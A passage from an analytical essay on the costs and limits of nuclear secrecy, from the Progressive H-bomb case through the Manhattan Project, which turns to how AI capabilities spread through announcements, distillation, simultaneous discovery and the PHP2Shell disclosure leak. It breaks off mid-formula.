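Morland's errors had been a central issue in the sealed part of the case, which he was not allowed to follow. Kidder, the magazine's most experienced witness, swore that no American weapon he knew of worked the way Morland described. The defence argued that a country relying on the article would waste time on a bomb that could not work. The government answered that any competent physicist would notice the mistakes and correct them. Both arguments may be right, since an error that an experienced weapons group would spot at once could mislead a beginner.

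Morland learned of his main error from the court papers. In a defence brief that officials released after the withdrawal, he read that he had got the step wrong, and he found the correct explanation on the next page. Other papers showed that the magazine's lawyer, Munson, had listed the three concepts as he understood them, and that the Energy Department's director of classification had replied with a corrected list. Morland took further corrections from the 1956 report, press articles and an anonymous envelope. The six-month lawsuit led to the public getting a more accurate account of the hydrogen bomb than the one the government had tried to stop.

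### Did any country gain?

There is no public evidence that any government used the article. In a 2007 revision of his essay, Morland wrote that the world still had the same five acknowledged thermonuclear powers as in 1979, and concluded that time had proved the government's witnesses wrong. His count leaves out India, which announced a thermonuclear test in 1998, although many experts doubt that it fully worked. North Korea announced a hydrogen bomb test in 2017. Nobody has linked either programme to *The Progressive*.

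The lack of evidence proves little, because a weapons programme has no reason to reveal what its physicists read, and a magazine leaves no trace of its readers. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that the article saved some country time, and that if it did, there was only a 10 per cent chance that outsiders would have found out by now. Hearing nothing then lowers the 30 per cent to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28 per cent.

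The number of thermonuclear powers is also a poor test of whether publication helped other countries build the bomb. A country needs fission bombs, money and a political reason before it can use the idea, and one that had all three might have saved a year without anyone noticing. Even if such a gain were discovered, it would be hard to tell whether it came from Morland's article, Hansen's letter, the library reports or the affidavits.

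The physicist Freeman Dyson at first told Morland that millions of people would suffer because of the article. In a 1984 book he took the opposite view, arguing that with the mystery gone, bomb design would no longer attract first-rate scientists or feed their rivalries. His later argument is at least as speculative as the government's prediction.

The government's best defence was that even an imperfect secret delays other countries. Bethe made this argument in a December 1979 *New Yorker* profile. French scientists were not stupid, he said, yet they had taken ten years to find the central idea, so a country with fewer and less able scientists would take much longer. DeVolpi and colleagues counted eight years between the first French fission test and the first French hydrogen bomb, compared with seven for the United States, five for Britain, four for the Soviet Union and three for China.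 They suspected that France had lacked the political will or the money, not the idea. China's speed is hard to reconcile with Bethe's argument, and he admitted that he did not understand it. Kidder later believed he had persuaded Bethe that the idea was effectively public by the mid-1970s.

Bethe may still have been right about some countries. Delaying the spread of hydrogen bombs by even two or three years would be valuable, and few of the officials who warned that the article would shorten the work said by how much. But secrecy can delay the spread only while it holds. DeVolpi and colleagues concluded that the government should have ignored the article, leaving it as one more unconfirmed guess in a small magazine. They acknowledged that this was hindsight, though the government had some warning, since Senate staff had found one of the library reports ten months before the lawsuit. Ignoring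 the article would also have been risky, because a foreign specialist might have recognized the design without help from officials.

Delay also hurt the magazine. Knoll put its legal bills at $150,000 and called the financial effect catastrophic. He argued that the government benefits from censorship even if it eventually loses in court, because a story that might stop a disastrous policy can lose its value within hours. Morland's article was not that urgent, but a court that accepted the argument for delay here could also apply it to an urgent article.

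### What the case settled in law

The case settled very little, because after the government withdrew, the appeal court vacated the injunction without deciding whether Warren had been right to issue it. Warren had applied the Atomic Energy Act to an article by a private author who said he had used only public sources, and had found the Act neither too vague nor too broad. No higher court reviewed that finding, so the born secret doctrine remains in the law.

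The First Amendment Encyclopedia says that Warren's opinion still provides precedent. Lawyers can cite it, but a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one supported an order that no longer stands. The columnist Anthony Lewis was more worried that a court had stopped a publication for six months. He expected other administrations to make use of that, regardless of how the case ended.

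Morland had hoped to test the law itself, but his lawyers' most promising argument was that he had revealed nothing new. He complained that they had ended up defending a right to republish. Their argument would not help an author who had discovered a real secret.

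## What secrecy cost the nuclear programmes

The *Progressive* case left a small magazine with large legal bills, but nuclear secrecy mostly harmed people inside the programmes or citizens who never knew about them. Wellerstein writes in *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States* that American scientists grappled for years with what they called the "problem of secrecy", which was how to protect the country while letting research flourish. Secrecy also put workers in danger, hid medical experiments and left very few people to decide how to use the bomb.

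Some of these harms come with any secrecy, even when officials withhold only what an enemy could use. Others arise when officials use secrecy for a different purpose, such as avoiding blame. A government can end the second kind without revealing any secret it needs to keep, but it has to weigh the first kind against the benefits of secrecy.

### Safety at Oak Ridge

During the war, the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, Wilcox, a chemist who arrived there in October 1943, had to call uranium by its codename, "Tuballoy", or risk imprisonment.

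Richard Feynman, a young physicist who led a group of theorists at Los Alamos, described in *Los Alamos From Below* how secrecy nearly led to a disaster at Oak Ridge. By his account, the senior people there knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people below them did not know what they were making. The plant kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in its samples, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there. The army objected that its policy was to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place, but eventually let him go. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material in the same way. They said they would, and when he asked whether it would explode, he found that nobody there had considered the possibility.

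The army had considered the danger but misjudged it. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that a chain reaction can start in a water solution containing a small fraction of that amount. (Feynman first put the fraction at a tenth, then corrected it to a hundredth.) Such a reaction, called a criticality accident, would release a burst of radiation that could kill people nearby.

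Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much material could safely come together, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, where he found the plant in a worse state than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of material piled up in one room, but not another lot on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two lots could not be treated as fully separate when judging safety. A worker who knew only a limit for each room would have had no reason to look next door.

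A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman answered that people could not obey rules they did not understand. Using words Oppenheimer had given him for such an occasion, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then formed groups to make their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plants.

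Other sources support the outline of this story. *Searching for a response* (2019), a study of Feynman's wartime work on amplifiers, also says Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent accidents with uranium. It attributes the danger to inexpert technicians, though by Feynman's account the army had kept them inexpert. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* records that in late 1945 a scientist named Callihan set up a research group at another Oak Ridge plant to find safe limits for uranium compounds in the plant's equipment. So the danger was real, but Feynman recalled the exchange with the colonel decades later, and he was a practised storyteller. His remark that the plant "would have blown up" also goes further than his own explanation of the physics, which predicted deadly radiation.

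This problem was largely inherent in secrecy. The army had an ordinary military reason to keep bomb physics away from a large factory, and it was not hiding any wrongdoing. But the officers who decided what the plant needed to know did not understand the danger, and the physicists who understood it had not seen the plant. Still, the remedy revealed very little. Feynman's talk covered how neutrons behave and what absorbs them, which was elementary at Los Alamos. The army could have taught the staff this from the start without telling them anything about bomb design.

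### Compartmentalization and the speed of research

After the war Szilard blamed compartmentalization for delaying the bomb. He told Congress that it had kept American scientists from realizing early on that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a weapon, because the people who knew the relevant facts were in separate groups. He is usually quoted as putting the delay at about eighteen months. If he was right, the test of July 1945 could have happened in early 1944.

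Groves defended the policy in his 1962 memoirs and called it the heart of security. He thought it also made the project more efficient, because it kept scientists from straying into other people's work.

Feynman's reminiscences contain evidence for both men. Los Alamos used IBM business machines for its longest calculations. Stanley Frankel, the physicist who had organized the work, became so fascinated by the machines that he spent his time making one of them print tables of arctangents while the real calculations slowed down. Groves could have cited Frankel as evidence that clever people neglect their work when they follow their own interests.

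But the soldiers who operated the machines had a different problem. The army had picked them for their engineering ability and then told them nothing, so they punched numbers into cards without knowing what the numbers meant. When Feynman took over, Oppenheimer got special permission for him to explain the purpose of the work. The group had solved three problems in the previous nine months. It now solved nine in three months, so its rate went from

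3 ÷ 9 = 1/3 of a problem a month to 9 ÷ 3 = 3 problems a month,

a ninefold increase. Feynman gave all the credit to the explanation, which is probably too generous. The group also had a new and more attentive leader, and it began running two or three problems through the machines at once. Even so, the soldiers invented several of the new methods themselves and worked through the night without supervision. Under compartmentalization they had already known all they needed, since nobody has to understand a number to punch it into a card. Their superiors could not have foreseen what they would invent once they understood the work.

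The same difficulty arose between laboratories. In the spring of 1943, Los Alamos learned more or less by accident about a uranium compound that looked promising as bomb material, and a review committee recommended a more systematic exchange of information. That summer, Los Alamos received such vague and contradictory estimates of when it would get uranium-235 and plutonium that its governing board said it could not plan its work. In November, Oppenheimer finally got permission to visit the production plants.

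The total harm from such barriers is hard to measure. Ten groups make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), any of which might have something useful to discuss. A security officer can approve the conversations he knows are necessary, but nobody finds out what the others would have produced. Szilard's estimate of an eighteen-month delay is uncertain too. The delay can hardly have come from the last part of the project, when Los Alamos was waiting for the plants to produce enough material. It is more plausible for 1940 and 1941, the period he was complaining about, but the uranium committee rarely met in those years and the government spent little, which would have caused delay even if everyone had talked freely.

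Klaus Fuchs is Groves's best evidence for compartmentalization. Fuchs learned about the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, the main exception to the policy, where any staff member with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend a weekly colloquium meant to give a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Stricter rules might have limited what he could pass on, but they would also have made it harder for everyone else to solve the bomb's problems.

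Secrecy slowed the Soviet project as well. In his interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway said that Kurchatov could not tell most of his physicists which information came from spies. Many of them thought another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Because the physicists did not know where the answers had come from, they had to redo the work. The repetition had some value, since it tested reports that Beria had suspected were a trap.

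### The memorandum on human experiments

Before the spring of 1947, doctors connected with the Manhattan Project injected seventeen people with plutonium to study how it spreads through the body and leaves it. President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) later reconstructed how the Atomic Energy Commission handled the results.

In December 1946 the project's former deputy medical director, Hymer Friedell, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients, because the declassification guide already allowed everything in it. According to ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, a declassification officer of the new commission overruled him in February. The officer thought the doctors had probably obtained consent, but the report did not mention any. Without the necessary documents, he wrote, the experimenters and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit".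 The commission reclassified the report on 31 March.

On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood made this a general policy in a memorandum to Fidler, the commission's declassification official. The Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) printed the passage that became notorious after the memorandum's release. Haywood wanted officials to withhold, and classify as secret, any document that referred to experiments on humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". ACHRE quotes a note from May in which Fidler shows that his staff at first thought the policy covered even routine checks on plant workers. Another colonel then told him that it applied only when someone had deliberately put material into a person's body.

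The commission's acting medical adviser, Albert Holland, wanted to go further. In September he proposed classifying as confidential every document that mentioned a known medical or public health hazard, and all records of workers' exposure to classified substances. He also wanted to classify any other medical paper that would cause "mass hysteria" among employees or the public, or encourage claims against the commission. Until at least April 1949, insurance and public relations officials reviewed medical research reports before release.

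This was an abuse of secrecy. Friedell had seen no security reason to withhold the report, and in July 1947 the directors of two divisions at Argonne said that its release would not harm the national interest. ACHRE acknowledges that some officials may honestly have thought bad publicity would endanger national security by weakening support for the weapons programme. But that argument would let the government hide any failure in a programme it considered important.

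The commission's ethical rules made the concealment worse. In two letters in 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required doctors to obtain consent and to have some hope of helping the patient. Officials could declassify earlier experiments only if they had met the same conditions. None of the seventeen plutonium injections had, so they stayed secret. In 1950 scientists gathered the results into a fuller report, which became the basis for widespread safety procedures but was not available to the public until 1971.

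ACHRE also found that the commission publicly said secrecy should be limited to national security while privately applying these other grounds. A patient's family could not have discovered this, because they would have had to read the document to learn why it was classified. Secrecy kept most of the people who could have objected from knowing what the commission was doing, though it did not require the commission to behave this way. After about 1950, according to ACHRE, the government rarely classified the existence of such research, although in the early 1970s officials reportedly still cited public relations as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections.

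### Who could debate the use of the bomb

In the spring of 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. It had eight members and an advisory panel of four physicists. Most people who worked on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making, and Congress and the public could not discuss the bomb because they did not know it existed.

The best-organized dissent came from the Chicago laboratory where Fermi had achieved the first chain reaction. John Mark Hansen, a political scientist, explains in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* that the main work had moved elsewhere by 1943, which gave the Chicago scientists time to think about the consequences. They wanted to show Japan the bomb's power and give it a chance to surrender before the bomb was used. In July 1945 about seventy scientists signed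 a petition Szilard had written to the president, but Truman apparently never saw it.

Before Hiroshima, much of this was unavoidable. A public debate would have warned Japan and revealed to every government that the United States expected the bomb to work. But the signatories already knew the secret, so the president could have heard them without disclosing anything. Hearing them probably would not have changed his decision. The four physicists on the advisory panel considered a demonstration but could not propose one they thought likely to end the war.

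The case for excluding the public weakened once everyone knew about the bomb. The Chicago scientists then campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, and Hansen counts the Atomic Energy Act among their successes. But the Act also created the category of Restricted Data, so the new civilian agency began with wider legal powers to keep information secret than the army had held.

In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Wellerstein said that secrecy had certainly contributed to the enormous size of the American nuclear stockpile, because most people had no idea how large it was. His claim is easier to accept if secrecy was one cause among several, since rivalry with the Soviet Union also affected the stockpile. He also said that even scholars tell him too much is secret for outsiders to discuss who may order a nuclear attack, although a lot of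 information on the subject is public. People who assume they cannot know enough leave the question to officials, so a very small group decides something that affects hundreds of millions.

### What the Americans did not tell Stalin

Bohr thought that the United States and Britain should tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, so that the common danger could become a basis for cooperation. The Interim Committee also eventually recommended that Truman tell him. James Byrnes, who became Secretary of State in July 1945, opposed the idea. At Potsdam, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman recalled Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan, the British Foreign Secretary recalled him saying thank you, and Stalin's interpreter recalled only a nod.

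Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he largely agreed with Bohr when he began writing *Stalin and the Bomb*, his history of the Soviet project, but no longer did by the end. He finds it very hard to imagine Stalin seeing the bomb as a common threat, and thinks Stalin would have wanted his own anyway. But he still believes it would have been better for Truman to say frankly that the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on the bomb, that the United States planned to use it against Japan, and that the two countries would have to discuss how to control it afterwards. Holloway thinks this might have reduced some of the lasting damage the bomb did to their relations. He says he does not know, and concedes that Stalin might have taken the statement as a threat.

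Such a statement would have given away little about the bomb, since Stalin already knew about the project from his agents and Truman could have refused to discuss the design. It would mainly have revealed the plan to use the bomb on Japan, which Stalin probably did not know. Any gain would have been modest, because the two governments were already quarrelling over Poland. But the silence continued after Hiroshima. According to Holloway, Moscow and Washington did not discuss the substance of the problem until negotiations opened at the United Nations in June 1946. By then secrecy was no longer the obstacle. Byrnes hoped to use the bomb to put political pressure on the Soviet Union, and Stalin was determined not to look intimidated.

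### Twenty years hence

Tolman's committee, which drew up the criteria for releasing wartime research in November 1945, also considered the long-term effects of secrecy on the country. In the passage Quist prints, the committee thought there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years. But it believed that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in the longer run, "perhaps twenty years hence", and that completely free and open science would make the country strongest by then.

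The committee gave no figures, but a simple example shows why the length of time matters. Suppose that a country's technical capacity grows by 5 per cent a year with open science and by 4 per cent with secrecy. After five years the secretive country has

(1.04 ÷ 1.05)^5 ≈ 0.95

of the capacity it would otherwise have had, a loss of about 5 per cent. After twenty years it has

(1.04 ÷ 1.05)^20 ≈ 0.83,

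a loss of about 17 per cent. The benefit of secrecy tends to shrink over the same period, as rivals discover things independently. A policy that makes sense before an expected war can therefore become harmful without anyone changing it.

ACHRE found that officials who had a good reason to classify something seldom considered when the reason would expire, and information that was born secret often stayed secret. This was neglect more than abuse, and it can be hard to correct. Wellerstein has found that many nuclear documents remain secret only because nobody has yet reviewed them.

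Manley and the three other senior reviewers took a stronger position than Tolman's committee. They warned Groves in 1946 that facts of nature could not stay secret for long, and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two was bad for the national welfare. The first claim is convincing for something like the number of neutrons released in fission, which any good laboratory can measure. It is less convincing for weapon designs and test results, which depend on choices and equipment that a rival may not have. The second claim is harder to defend, since a year can matter a great deal in a war.

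American nuclear science was not disastrously weak in 1965, but that does not refute the committee, because the government had not kept everything secret. It had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, and in 1947 reviewers recommended releasing more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 they examined.

### What secrecy can protect

The best argument for nuclear secrecy is that it gives diplomats more time to act. In his interview with D'Agostino, Wellerstein put this argument as charitably as he could, saying that secrecy may not stop a country from building a bomb but still gives diplomats that time if it makes the work slower or more expensive. He did not think the argument was crazy, but he said that evidence for it was hard to find.

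There is some evidence that secrecy can delay a rival's programme. Holloway believes that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without help from spies, but more slowly. If leaked information sped up their work, better security would have delayed the bomb. American physicists also kept their carbon measurement from Germany in 1940, and Germany gave up on carbon, which could have worked in a reactor. But a delay does little good if nobody acts during it. The American monopoly lasted four years, and the American and Soviet governments spent almost the whole first year without seriously discussing how to control the weapon.

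Wellerstein thinks nuclear secrets are probably worth much less than the secrecy system implies. A nuclear weapon requires experienced people and a huge industry as well as information, whereas some technologies, such as computer viruses, consist entirely of information. He thinks that countries' success or failure in getting the bomb has usually depended on politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage rather than secrecy. In his view, the Soviet Union used Fuchs's information mainly to check and coordinate its own work. That may understate the information's value, since the first Soviet bomb copied the American design.

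Wellerstein also explains how officials can keep too much secret even when each decision seems reasonable. Releasing one technical fact usually brings a small benefit, such as helping some physics research. At worst it helps a hostile state or a terrorist, and it cannot be undone, so waiting another few years looks sensible. When officials make that choice about thousands of facts, the public can no longer follow the subject.

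The loss grows faster than the number of secrets. Suppose that an outsider needs ten facts to understand a question, and that officials withhold one fact in ten at random. The chance that all ten are public is

0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent.

If officials withhold half of the facts, an outsider who needs ten of them has about a one in a thousand chance (0.5^10) of having them all. The same arithmetic favours secrecy when the outsider is a rival trying to design a weapon. But a rival can often measure or calculate a missing fact, while a citizen has no way to measure or calculate how many bombs the country has.

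So it matters a great deal which facts officials withhold. A review of Wellerstein's book by the Federation of American Scientists gives the example of Hazel O'Leary, who as Secretary of Energy between 1993 and 1997 released a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the stocks of bomb material and much else. Environmentalists, historians, arms controllers and fusion researchers had all wanted different things from her department, which also held a good deal of technical data that nobody wanted or that everyone agreed should stay secret. The reviewer thinks Wellerstein underrates her initiative but accepts that its lasting effect was limited, because her successors were more like her predecessors.

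Wellerstein sees no complete solution, because an official often cannot explain why something is secret without revealing it. But he thinks it helped when classification officials in the 1990s met historians and people who lived near weapons plants or downwind of the test sites. The officials learned what outsiders needed to know, and could sometimes tell them a little more without revealing secrets.

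## How knowledge that something is possible spreads in AI

Officials who kept nuclear facts secret could count on a rival needing years to build the plants, whatever it learned. AI companies have no such assurance, because their strongest rivals often already have the computers they would need. A rival can also learn from a company's announcements, query its products or find the same result independently. Even a hint that a secret exists may prompt a rival to look for it.

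### Announcement: from o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Such systems soon became known as reasoning models. The release showed that the approach worked, since o1 did far better at competition mathematics than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI also revealed the method in outline, saying that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and with more time to think before answering. But it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

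The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. R1 performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and it was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. DeepSeek's paper described how the company had trained R1 and named two approaches it had tried without success. Other developers therefore learned much more about how to build such a model from DeepSeek than from OpenAI.

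It is unclear how much the announcement of o1 contributed to R1. DeepSeek had published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, and used it again for R1. DeepSeek may have learned more from the announcement about how much effort the idea deserved than about what to try.

AI companies in 2024 were already spending heavily and, unlike governments before Hiroshima, didn't need to be persuaded that the work might succeed. When news leaks that something is possible in AI, companies therefore mostly reassign researchers and computers they already have. They can do that within weeks, whereas Stalin had to create a new directorate and build an industry.

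A common measure of how fast abilities spread is the lag between the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the best closed models.

This lag is the time followers take to match a result. They learn that the result is possible on the day it is announced, then spend the remaining months working out the method and training a model. The comparison also covers only released models, and the leading companies keep stronger ones for internal use, so followers are further behind the leaders' private knowledge than the figure suggests.

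### Access: distillation

No Soviet physicist could buy an American bomb and experiment with it, but anyone with an account can question a commercial AI model. Distillation uses this access to train one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the useful answers, and adjusts the student until it finds those answers more probable. If *x* is a question, *y* the teacher's answer and θ the student's parameters, training reduces the sum of

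−log *p*_θ(*y* | *x*)

over all the saved pairs, where *p*_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives to that answer. The developer never sees the teacher's parameters or learns how its maker trained it. Distillation thus passes on some of a model's skill without revealing the route or the details behind it, which had no counterpart in the nuclear case.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, gives an early example. In a November 2024 paper, two months after the o1 preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers, then trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. At an illustrative price of ten cents an answer, the original 5,000 would have cost $500. OpenAI had hidden o1's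 raw reasoning, but the answers it sold were still useful for training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still requires advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A company that used only distillation would always have to wait for someone else to build a better model.

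The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting in Chengdu that July.

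The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in its own answer. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is widespread but not how far behind the Chinese models would be without it. Cutting off access and seeing whether the gap widened would provide better evidence. The o1 case suggests that both explanations are partly right, since within five months one Chinese group had trained a model on o1's answers and another had released a reasoning model using its own training method.

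Ideas and models also travel from China to the United States. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) points out that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

### Simultaneous discovery: the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Keeping a discovery secret achieves little if a rival is about to make it too. In October 2026 two companies solved the same famous problem in theoretical computer science within days of each other.

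The problem concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2^*n* steps. In 1999 two computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no method can do fundamentally better. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had refuted this by finding an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Within a day Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. Anthropic says the model found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. *AI Models Independently Refute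 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) gives the same date.

Neither algorithm has any practical use. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But the timing is useful because it shows that if Anthropic had wanted to keep the algorithm to itself, the secret would have lasted ten days.

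The dates rule out OpenAI's announcement as the source of Anthropic's algorithm. They don't rule out rumours of OpenAI's work, which must have begun before the announcement. But two companies that apply similar models to the same famous problems could succeed at about the same time without a leak.

A simple model shows how competition reduces the value of silence. Suppose that *n* rivals are searching independently and that each would need *T* months on average, with the same chance of success every month. The average wait until one of them succeeds is then

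*T* ÷ *n*.

If *T* is 12 months, a discoverer who says nothing can expect a lead of a year over a single rival but only three months over the first of four. If announcing the result cuts *T* to three months, because everyone now knows that the search will succeed, the expected lead over a single rival falls by nine months, to three months. With four rivals, it falls by a little over two months, to about three weeks. The real lead may be shorter than the formula gives, because rivals who use similar models are likely to succeed at about the same time, when the models become good enough.

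It can be hard for outsiders to tell independent discovery from a leak. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Live Science reported both accounts that month. The order of publication doesn't show whether word of an unfinished result helped a competitor with enormous computing power to publish first, or whether two groups reached similar ideas separately.

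### Hints: PHP2Shell

The PHP2Shell case shows what outsiders can do with a hint. PHP2Shell is the name security researchers gave to two flaws in PHP, a programming language that, by some estimates, runs on more than 70 per cent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a server.

A developer noticed signs of the more serious flaw in 2024. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody then knew how to exploit it, and work on a fix stalled repeatedly over months. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault the same day. Once they had proof that an attack was possible, the security staff immediately made the fix their top priority.

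The two reports were less independent than they look. Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that gave open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). Two groups with access to the same company's models are more likely to find the same fault at the same time. Krazit adds that such models can quickly turn a newly found flaw into an attack, which is why the finders tried to keep both flaws quiet until a fix was ready.

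The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, until two days before the planned release, and then the information came out in stages. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online, which revealed that the flaws existed. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes a user who had posted the numbers to warn others and did not know about any embargo. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that copies kept circulating after Calif deleted the video, and that they revealed more about how the flaws worked. Early on 21 October, before the agreed time, a company called Chainguard released software containing the fix. A fix can reveal the details of a flaw, since an attacker can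 compare the new version of the software with the old one to see what changed.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by pointing to reports that attacks had already begun. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the fixes, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, also dates the first attempts to 17 October. If these reports are right, somebody knew about the flaw before the public leak, either from an insider or by finding it independently. Defenders would then have learned more from the leak than that attacker did.

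The hint attracted attackers quickly. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a study by a firm that runs decoy servers, dates the first request that looked like an attack to 21:57 UTC on 20 October, seven hours after the numbers began circulating and about 16 hours before the official fix. But the PHP Foundation watched several supposed attack programs spread that evening and found none that worked.

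By the afternoon of 26 October, nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organization, and there had been no mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a laboratory in Delft recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. A researcher at Perplexity saw attacks succeed 35 times, but on decoy servers he had set up to make success easy. The security firm Trail of Bits had a working attack that it did not release, and its chief executive said the attack worked on standard configurations.

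Learning that the flaws existed was therefore much easier than building an attack that worked reliably. The situation may have worsened after 26 October. Ferreira reported on 4 November, in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), that a new attack combining several flaws was doing severe damage to servers. On 3 December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

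It is hard to say how much harm the leak did, because it also warned the defenders, a warning the people of Hiroshima never had. Many sites went offline before the fix arrived, and the developers released the fix a day early. The secret had a planned end, which makes it closer to the short delay that Szilard wanted in 1939 than to the permanent secrecy of bomb designs. But Greig cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a fix, which would leave their owners in danger even if the secret had been kept until the planned date.

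### Ord's argument from Los Alamos

All of these cases involved companies that published results, sold access or told outsiders about a flaw. A project that did none of this might keep its ideas secret for longer, but Ord doubts that it could do so for long enough to matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, summarizes his argument. Some people propose putting off safety work until a project is close to building powerful AI, when researchers will know what kind of system they have to control. The project would then use its lead over rivals to do that work. Ord answers that, even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak about as fast as they did from the American and British bomb programmes, so rivals would stay close behind and leave little time for safety work.

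The nuclear evidence supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Spies got the main ideas out, but the first Soviet test still came four years after the American one. A lead that long would give AI safety researchers a great deal of time. Ord's conclusion therefore depends on AI rivals using a leaked idea much faster than the Soviet Union could.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on sources up to 2021, argues that spies can help a follower most when the leader's advantage consists of a few simple, abstract ideas. They can help less if the scaling hypothesis is true, meaning that existing techniques will produce transformative AI once developers make the models large enough. The leader would then be ahead mainly because it has more computing power, which a spy cannot steal. The o1 case appears to fall between these two, since the idea behind reasoning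 models was simple to state but DeepSeek still had to find a workable method and train a large model.

An AI project might also leak more than Los Alamos did, because an AI company normally needs customers to pay for its research and Los Alamos had none. In one respect, then, Ord's comparison makes secrecy look easier than it would be, because it assumes a degree of isolation that a commercial company would find very expensive.

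### Chips in place of uranium

The effect of a leaked idea depends on how long a rival needs to act on it. Let *I* be the time a rival would need to find the idea independently and *B* the time it needs to turn the idea into a working system. The rival's lag is

*I* + *B*,

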